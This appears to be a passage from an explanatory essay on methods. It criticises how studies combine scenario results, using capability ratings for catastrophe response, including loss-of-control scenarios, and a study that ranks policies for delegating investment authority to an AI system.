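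The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules share a structure. Most require a rating of at least 2 for effectiveness and then count scenarios equally. None distinguishes losses more finely than three levels of severity, from national to existential. Counting scenarios equally makes the results depend on which scenarios are listed, and the researchers cite a warning example from American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 official scenarios concerned terrorism. Fixing the features in advance makes this kind of bias easier to see.

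Scoring capabilities one at a time can also mislead a government that cannot afford all of them. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would make the whole response fail. A government that bought only the six highest-scoring capabilities might gain almost nothing in those scenarios. It would have to compare whole packages of capabilities, and it might find that spending on a partial package does more good against biological attacks, where few capabilities are indispensable.

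*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) combines its scenarios by averaging ranks. The study compares policies for deciding how much authority over investments to give an AI system, in four scenarios that differ in the quality of the AI. One policy adjusts the AI's authority as evidence about its quality arrives. This policy's average rank is 3.00 for investment performance and 1.25 for governance, which implies that it came first for governance in three scenarios and second in one. The study averages the two figures to get 2.125, the best overall rank.

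Average ranks do not show how much worse the policy performed than its rivals as an investor, or how much it gained on governance. Half of the overall rank comes from the study's own governance objective. The study separately reports that when the AI is fragile, the adaptive policy reduces the portfolio's largest fall in value by 18.65% compared with following the AI directly. An investor who fears ruin would find that figure more useful than the rank.
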